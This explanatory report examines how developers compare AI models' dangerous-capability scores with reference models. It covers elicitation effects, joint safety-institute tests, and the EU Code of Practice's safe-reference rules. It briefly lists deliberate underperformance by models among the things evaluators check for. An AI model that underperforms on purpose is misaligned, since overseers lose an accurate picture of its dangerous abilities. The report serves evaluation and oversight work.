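Government institutes have also tested the same models together. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three published joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and finds none since. In the first, the US, UK and Singapore institutes ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three ordinary benchmarks. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the institutes wanted to learn how to test jointly and accepted that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy.

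The third exercise is more useful here because part of it covered cyber attack. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two unnamed open models, E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier tasks. All three testers started from the same settings, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and then changed one setting at a time.

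Most changes had little effect. In a statistical model of all the runs, neither different prompts nor removing one of the tools had a significant effect. But when the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F's success hardly changed. Seah and colleagues suggest that other sampling settings were responsible. Model F's settings excluded unlikely words at every temperature and Model E's didn't, so using the same temperature didn't make the two models' sampling alike.

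Prompts that made no significant difference could still have changed the distance between the models. On Intercode, E scored 67.5% and F 56.5% with the basic prompt, a distance of 0.47. With added instructions to reason step by step, they scored 62.0% and 55.6%, and the distance fell to 0.26. The drop may be due to chance, but it is larger than the standard error of 0.15 that developers might aim for in a bridge run.

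The mostly reassuring results have a narrow scope. The institutes made small changes to one shared set-up rather than building a separate harness for each model. Both models were also weak, solving only around a tenth of Cybench's tasks.

Equal token budgets also affected E and F differently. On Cybench, E used up its 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts, while F usually stopped earlier. More tokens wouldn't have helped E much, since doubling the limit barely changed its success rate. Neither model gained much beyond one million tokens, but stronger models on the UK institute's cyber ranges were still improving at 100 million. The tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that a weak reference gains much less from a large budget than a strong new model does.

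The distance between two models therefore depends on the budget, even when both models are given the same budget. Suppose R1 scores 30% with any budget, while a new model scores 50% with a small budget and 65% with a large one. The new model is 0.85 ahead with the small budget and 1.47 ahead with the large one. Both figures are correct, but a developer that reports the first makes its model look safer than a developer that reports the second. Developers therefore have to use the same budget as each other, as well as the same budget for both models.

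### Who gains from unequal elicitation

A developer that wants its new model to look safe benefits from putting a lot of effort into eliciting the reference and little into eliciting its own model. Suppose A's careful work raises R1's log-odds by 0.3, and its carelessness lowers its own model's by 0.3. R1 now scores 37% instead of 30%, and A's model scores 53% instead of 60%. Neither change would look suspicious, but the distance between the models falls by about half, from 1.25 to 0.65.

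A developer that wants its model to look capable, perhaps to sell it for cyber defence, gains from eliciting it more thoroughly than the reference model. The same company might want its model to look less capable in its safety report and more capable in its marketing.

A team can bias the comparison without cheating if it stops improving its harness when its own model's result looks acceptable, but keeps working while the reference's score looks too low. There seems to be no public case of a developer manipulating a reference model's hazard score, but hardly any developers report such scores yet.

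Under-eliciting the reference makes the new model look too dangerous, which may cause a false alarm or an unnecessary delay. Under-eliciting the tested model can hide a dangerous skill. Reference models should reduce the first error, because a developer that wants to look safe has a reason to elicit them fully. It can inflate the reference's results only by breaking the agreed rules, for instance by giving the reference extra attempts or training it on the test tasks, and other developers that run the same reference may notice.

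Reference models do little about the second error. Before release, usually only the developer and a few chosen testers can run the tested model, so its elicitation is harder to check. Ordinary hazard scores already have this weakness.

### Common harnesses and equal budgets

A common harness treats the reference the same way at every developer, so any handicap it puts on R1 affects A's and B's distances equally. But the harness may suit one developer's new model better than the other's. A fairer version would fix the tasks, tools, number of attempts and budget, but let each model use its developer's recommended method for calling tools and keeping its reasoning. Those recommendations are public for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test would be less uniform, since one company's method of summarising a long conversation may be better than another's. An attacker would benefit from that difference too, so hazard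 tests should include it.

Developers also need a common unit for the budget. Lee and Brumley argue for counting turns, because a cost limit penalises models whose owners charge more and a time limit penalises models with slow APIs. They cite another exploit test in which a two-hour limit allowed some models about eight times as many turns as others. But in their own test, the number of tokens that a model wrote per turn varied about threefold. For hazard tests, a cost limit has the advantage of reflecting the limit that many attackers face. Developers could cap one unit and publish the other two, so that readers can see when a model had far more turns, time or money.

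### Reporting default and best-effort results

No single set-up is fair to every model, so developers could report two results for both the reference and the tested model. The first would come from a simple, agreed harness, and the second from the best set-up that the developer could find. Suppose B's model scores 30% with the default and 40% with best effort, and R1 scores 10% and 17%. B's model could then be any of these distances above R1:

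| | R1, default (10%) | R1, best effort (about 17%) |
|---|---|---|
| B's model, default (30%) | 1.35 | 0.75 |
| B's model, best effort (40%) | 1.79 | 1.19 |

The two matched comparisons, 1.35 and 1.19, are close. A developer could choose a mismatched one instead, either 0.75 to look safe or 1.79 to look capable. Publishing all four scores would expose such a choice and show how much each model gained from the extra work, which was 0.44 for B's model and 0.60 for R1. If a developer's own model gains far more than every reference, readers have reason to ask how much work went into the references.

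ARC Prize has begun to do something similar. It now reports results from both of its harnesses and labels each one (*ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*).

"Best effort" needs a limit, or a developer can try more set-ups on its own model and get a higher score partly by luck. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50% in every set-up, it tries each of 100 tasks once with each set-up, and half the variance in its score comes from randomness in its answers. The best of ten set-ups would score about 55% on average, 0.22 higher in log-odds, even though none is better than the others. Developers could avoid this by trying the same number of set-ups on every model, choosing the best on a small group of tasks, and reporting scores only on the rest. They could also publish the staff time spent on each model, though outsiders would find that hard to verify.

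### Known scores on public tasks

The third-reference check misses cases where a developer elicits all its references equally poorly. Comparing a reference's results on public tasks with its best published scores, as suggested earlier for open-weight models, would catch these cases because the published scores come from outside the developer's own tests.

ExploitBench could be used to test for cyber attack ability, since its software is public. But a score of 13 out of 41 flaws is only about two standard errors below the best published score of 22, so a test of this size would reliably detect only very large elicitation failures. Running GPT-5.5 three times on all 41 flaws would cost about $6,300 in the common harness or $1,200 in Codex.

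If the reference scores well on public tasks, the harness works on those tasks, but a developer could still put less effort into the reference's prompts for its private set. It would therefore also help to run the tested model on the same public tasks. After release, outsiders could repeat both runs. If they find a much larger gap between the two models than the developer reported, the developer probably elicited its new model too weakly. For hazard tasks, outsiders would need a version without refusals, which the public rarely gets.

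### Outside checks

Independent testers have less reason to favour one model, but their access is often unequal. The UK institute could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of GPT-5, according to its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). Charnock and colleagues explain that reading a model's reasoning helps a tester tell a refusal or a poor attempt from a real limit on the model's ability. A tester who can do this for only one of two models will find and fix more of that model's refusals and poor attempts.

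Testers also get unequal time with the two models. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas a reference model may have been public for a year, long enough for testers to learn how to get good results from it. Outside testers are likely to underestimate the new model's lead, while a developer that knows its own model best is likely to overestimate it. If both report a distance from the same reference on the same tasks, the true value may lie between their figures. But if the developer deliberately held its own model back, both figures would be too low.

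Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators, from black-box access with minimal information to full access that includes fine-tuning. The EU Code of Practice asks companies to give "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. To check that both models were elicited equally, a tester would need at least the developer's logs for both, a list of every set-up the developer tried, and a statement of whether the developer tested a fine-tuned version of its own model. With those, the tester could rerun a sample of tasks and attest to the result without publishing any of them.

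The reference model's owner could also help check the elicitation. OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings. An owner that reviewed a competitor's harness on public tasks would quickly notice if it discarded the model's reasoning or broke its tool calls. But the owner may want its model to look strong or weak, so the competitor would need to check the owner's advice against the scores that other developers get.

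## What a relative result can decide about risk

Even when a developer elicits both models equally well, a distance from a reference shows only which model is better at the developer's tasks. A's model is 1.25 above R1, but both could be harmless or both dangerous. To conclude anything about danger, A needs other evidence of how risky R1 is, and its tasks have to track the harm in question.

Suppose volunteers with little training try to attack a simulated network in a trial. Those who use R1 do no better than those with a search engine, while those who use R2 succeed far more often. The point at which a model becomes dangerous then lies between 0 and 1 on the scale from R1 to R2. A model at −0.5 is probably safe, and one at 1.5 probably isn't. A's model, at 0.64, and B's, at 0.82, fall between the two references, so the trial doesn't show whether either is dangerous. More hazard tasks would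 measure their positions more precisely but wouldn't show where the danger begins. Another trial, with a reference between R1 and R2, would narrow the range.

### Relative capability assessments

Companies already use comparisons to decide whether a model needs closer study. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes practices used by the industry group's members, including the "relative capability assessment". A new model can pass this assessment if it is less capable than a model that the developer has already judged safe without safeguards. It can also pass if it is about as capable as a model that particular safeguards have made safe, and the developer will give the new model similar safeguards.

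In both cases, the judgement about the older model has to come from somewhere else. The Forum describes two more demanding kinds of test that could supply it. A bottleneck assessment checks for a specific skill, such as carrying out laboratory protocols, that experts believe an attacker must have to cause severe harm. A threat simulation, like the trial above, has people attempt a large part of an attack with and without the model.

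It is harder for a developer to pass by copying the reference model's safeguards when that model belongs to a competitor, because the competitor's filters are usually private and the same safeguard may be easier to get around on a different model. Neither problem can be seen in a capability score.

The Forum's conditions for a fair comparison mostly match the precautions in earlier sections, such as prompting both models the same way and checking for leaked test data, refusals and deliberate underperformance. The Forum also wants developers to repeat the tests with varied prompts and to compare models at similar stages of development. A half-trained version of a new model could score below a finished reference model but overtake it by release.

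How much a small gain matters depends on how close the reference is to the level of concern. Suppose a new model scores 0.3 above its reference in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.3, so its true lead could be about 0.9. If the reference is 2.5 below the level of concern, the new model is still about 1.6 below it even with that lead, but if the reference is only 0.5 below, the new model may already have crossed it. The Forum therefore accepts modest gains when a model is far from a threshold but recommends deeper testing as models approach one. Some developers also decide in advance that a certain gain or amount of time will trigger a fuller assessment, regardless of where the threshold is.

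A new kind of ability can invalidate the comparison. For example, a model that learns to guide a novice through laboratory work from camera images may be more dangerous than a reference model that scores higher on every written test. The Forum leaves such cases to subject experts.

It also acknowledges that benchmarks are only indirectly connected to real risks. Capture-the-flag exercises cover a few aspects of a cyber attack, and isolated biology tasks leave out real obstacles such as getting dangerous materials. A score can therefore overstate or understate the danger. Developers often don't check whether a benchmark measures what they think it does, and they may run and score the same benchmark differently.

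### METR's fixed ceilings

Companies well behind the frontier can use a simpler rule. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy that such companies can adapt, treats a model as safe with respect to catastrophic risk if it scores below set ceilings on general tests, scores below other ceilings on easy-to-run tests related to hazards, and has had no special training on chemical or biological data. If a model fails any of these conditions, the company has to begin fuller hazard evaluations and adopt safeguards that match the results.

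The template leaves the ceilings blank but lists scores to set them by. These are the ones for biology:

| Test | Human experts | Stronger reference model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 79% | 73.1% (o1-preview) | 57.4% |
| BioLP-Bench (laboratory protocols) | 38.4% | 33% (o1) | 20% |

The ceilings should be well below the scores of both the human experts and the frontier models of early 2024. Because o1-preview and o1 came out later that year, a company that follows this wording should start from GPT-4o. On BioLP-Bench, that means a ceiling below 20% instead of below 33%. The company also has to copy the scoring method used for each benchmark. The models' ProtocolQA scores use the most common of 32 answers, while their BioLP-Bench scores are based on a single attempt.

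Some errors are harmless under this rule. The o1-preview score comes from a version with safeguards, so refusals may have lowered it, but a lower reference score only makes the ceiling stricter. Leaked test questions raise the new model's score and trigger the fuller evaluation sooner than necessary. Poor elicitation of the new model is still dangerous because it can keep a capable model's score below the ceiling.

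METR ties the ceilings to a date, so they don't rise as frontier models improve. A company whose models have exceeded the ceilings therefore can't use them. In the fuller evaluations, the template still allows a company to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability by comparing the model's general ability with that of one that has already undergone those evaluations.

### Safe reference models in the EU Code of Practice

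The EU has a formal version of this comparison. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most advanced models, including help with weapons and large cyber attacks. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out the duties for these risks.

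If a company's new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model", Appendix 2 doesn't require the company to have outsiders evaluate the new model before release, give them free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its Model Report. The company still has to identify the risks, run benchmarks, and justify the comparison in the Model Report it sends to the AI Office, which enforces these rules.

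A model can serve as a safe reference for one risk and not for another. For each risk, it must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Code's publication, or it has completed the Code's full risk assessment. In the second case, the company must have found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report.
2. The company making the comparison has "sufficient visibility" into the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code presumes this for the company's own models. It also presumes it if the company has all the information it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including the model's parameters.
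3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then pass a comparison with the reference. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must all be equal to or lower than the reference's, "within a negligible margin of error". The company must also not know of any difference, such as in architecture or safeguards, that could materially raise the risk. The Code compares single versions of models, so a version without safeguards can't pass based on the results of a version that has them.

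These conditions fill both gaps left by a relative result alone. The full assessment provides a judgement about the reference, and the review of possible harms should catch dangers that the benchmarks don't measure.

### The benchmark test and the safety margin

Requiring every score to be equal or lower is stricter than it sounds. If a new model is exactly as able as the reference, chance will put it above the reference on about half of all benchmarks. With five independent benchmarks, it would score at or below the reference on all five only about 3% of the time. The Code therefore needs some tolerance, and it also lets companies disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.

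How a company treats measurement error can greatly affect whether a new model passes. Suppose the reference model solves 50 of 100 tasks. If the company only has to show that the new model isn't significantly better, the new model could solve 63 and still pass. A company could make the test even easier to pass by using fewer tasks.

The Code takes the opposite approach by requiring a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for missing information about the reference. A company could meet this requirement by showing with 95% confidence that the new model is no more than 0.2 above the reference in log-odds. To pass, the new model could solve at most 43 of the 100 tasks. With 1,000 tasks, it could solve up to about 51%, so the company would benefit from testing more thoroughly. The 0.2 is an invented figure. The Code sets no number, so companies can choose very different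 margins.

A reference can also lose its status, for instance if new evidence shows that it is riskier than its developer thought. The company then has six months to find another safe reference or complete the parts of the assessment that it skipped. Appendix 2 doesn't require the company to withdraw the new model in the meantime, but the company still has a general duty to keep risks acceptable. If a company has used one reference for several models, a mistake about that reference affects all of them.

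### Would an open-weight model qualify?

Downloading a model's weights isn't enough for the presumption of visibility. The full assessment also uses information about how the developer trained the model, and Z.ai hasn't disclosed the training data for GLM-5.2. A company could still argue that it knows enough without the presumption, since it can examine the architecture and test the model as much as it likes, but it would then need a wider safety margin to allow for what it doesn't know.

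The first condition is harder to meet. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out after July 2025, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists neither company as a signatory. There is no public sign that either model has completed the Code's assessment.

| Candidate | On the market early enough, or fully assessed? | Visibility | Likely to qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
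| Company's own model, fully assessed | Yes | Presumed | Yes |
| Company's own model from before 10 July 2025 | Yes | Presumed | Yes, unless there is evidence of unacceptable risk |
| Competitor's hosted model | Sometimes | Poor without the parameters | Rarely |
| GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 | Apparently not | Partial | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024 | Yes | Partial | Perhaps, but it is too weak to be of much use |

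An open-weight model from a signatory would have the best chance of serving as a reference model for several companies. Its developer would have to complete the full assessment and share the supporting information with those companies. Because anyone could remove the model's refusals, the assessment would also have to show that its risks are acceptable without them.

A model can therefore be a good reference for comparing A with B without qualifying as a safe reference under the Code. At best, each model on the example panel would qualify only for its own developer. If each company compares its new model with an older one of its own, the Code does little to make results from different companies comparable. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* criticizes providers' biological evaluations for still differing in methods, baselines and reporting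 formats.

### Elicitation under the Code

The benchmarks in Appendix 2 may be "light-weight", but they still fall under the Code's general rules for model evaluations. Appendix 3.2 of those rules requires state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities. Companies must at least match the elicitation that relevant attackers could manage, and the tools and software that the model is likely to have in normal use. The methods listed include fine-tuning, better prompts and more computing time.

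Samwald and colleagues don't explicitly require equal elicitation of the two models. Eliciting the new model thoroughly is cautious because it raises the score that has to stay below the reference's. Eliciting the reference thoroughly makes the test easier to pass, which is the incentive described in the previous section.

Better elicitation can also undermine the earlier judgement that the reference was safe. Suppose a company assessed its reference in January, when the model solved 30% of the tasks, and found the risks acceptable. By October, a better harness raises the reference's score to 45%, and the new model scores the same. The January decision was based on the 30% score, so it holds only if the company's safety margin was wide enough to cover a gain of 0.65 in log-odds. The Code requires that margin to allow for under-elicitation. If the margin was too narrow, the company has reasonable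 grounds to doubt that the reference is safe and should reassess it before comparing other models with it.

### How the rules stand in 2026

In September 2026, the European Commission still presented the July 2025 Code and mentioned no amendment. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs had asked for regular reviews, perhaps every two years. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets another part of the Code, examining who inside a company should be responsible for managing risk, but no similar study of Appendix 2 seems to exist.

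No company appears to have said publicly that it relied on the appendix. This is only weak evidence that none has, because qualifying models are exempt from the duty to publish a summary. Companies can prepare to use the appendix with a framework template from METR (2025), which includes a section on similarly safe or safer models. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker calls the idea a broad clause that helps keep the Code focused on the frontier.

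The AI Office doesn't have to accept a company's comparison. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It could therefore rerun both models on the same benchmarks.

### Creeping baselines

If each new model only has to be about as safe as the last, small increases in risk can add up, which is the "ratcheting" that STREAM warns about. Suppose R1 solves 30% of a task set, and each new model is 0.1 above the one before in log-odds. The first step raises the score by only two points, and a company would need more than 7,000 tasks to detect it reliably. After ten steps, the latest model solves 54%. The increase over R1 would be obvious even on 100 tasks, at more than three standard errors.

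The Code blocks the simplest version. A model that skipped parts of the full assessment because it resembled a safe reference hasn't completed that assessment, so it shouldn't be able to serve as the next reference. The text isn't explicit about this, and a company could argue that a model that used a permitted exemption has completed everything required of it. But the six-month rule treats "previously exempted" parts as unfinished, which supports the stricter reading.

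As an exception, models that were on the market before 10 July 2025 can be references without having passed the full assessment. On the day the Code came out, its chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models. Each developer could use its own model as a safe reference unless there are reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable. This leaves much to the developer's judgement, and the exception has no end date.

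The exception should matter less over time. GPT-5, released four weeks after the cut-off, is already about 18 points behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index, and a new flagship model has almost no chance of scoring below a model from before July 2025 on every relevant benchmark. The exception is more useful for small, cheap models. No newer model can qualify as a reference under it, so it can't produce a series of increasingly high-scoring references.

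The baseline can still rise through the full assessments. Each company defines its own risk tiers, which are levels of capability that call for particular safeguards, and decides what makes a risk acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level, so when a model reaches the highest tier, the company must add another. It can also revise its criteria if it records and explains the change. Martino Lena argues that the AI Office is enforcing the rules using definitions it has little power over. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make companies' choices visible without dictating them.

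Developers could make creep easier to see by reporting each new model's distance from one old reference as well as from the latest. Once the old model drops out of range, bridge runs can extend the comparison, though with the growing error described earlier. Reporting both distances would show how far capability has risen, but developers would still need direct evidence about harm to decide when to stop.

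### Added risk and total risk

The main practical argument for relative claims is that they take less work to establish. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most full evaluations of a systemic risk, and trials with human volunteers can take longer. If a new model is clearly weaker than one that has already passed, repeating the full evaluation would probably reveal little. The Frontier Model Forum finds that a relative assessment is usually enough for models behind the frontier. This lets evaluators spend their time on the models most likely to be dangerous.

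Some decisions also depend on added risk, meaning the difference that one more model makes. For example, the Code's security rules don't require a company to protect a model from theft if at least one open-weight model is more capable. A thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model, since anyone can download the stronger one. This is true even if the open-weight model is dangerous, so the Code doesn't require that model to be a safe reference.

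But a similar score doesn't guarantee that a model adds no risk. Suppose a new model and its reference each solve 30 of 100 tasks. An attacker with both models can solve 60 tasks if the two sets don't overlap, but only 30 if they are the same. The Forum describes a related danger, in which one model is good at generating ideas and another at carrying them out. To look for such combinations, developers should compare results task by task and count the tasks that only the new model solves.

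The risk a new model adds also depends on whether the reference stays available. If the owner of a hosted reference withdraws it or strengthens its safeguards, attackers lose access to its abilities. A new open-weight model with the same abilities would permanently restore that access, so it can add risk even if it was no more capable than the reference when released.

The most serious objection is that a dangerous reference makes a dangerous model look ordinary. B could truthfully report that its model is less capable than R2, at 40% against 50%. But in the trial at the start of this section, R2 helped untrained volunteers succeed far more often, so B's model might do the same. If R2 is widely available, B may be right that its model adds little risk. The total risk could still be unacceptable, though, and if every developer made the same argument, none would have a reason to add safeguards.

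Some companies' safety frameworks use similar reasoning in their "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases where a company might go ahead because competitors are deploying potentially unsafe systems. The AI Office told the Code's signatories at a July 2026 meeting that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). Digital-Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) reports that the AI Office also set strict requirements for evidence and procedure. A company that relies on such a clause has to do more than show that its model scores no higher than a competitor's.
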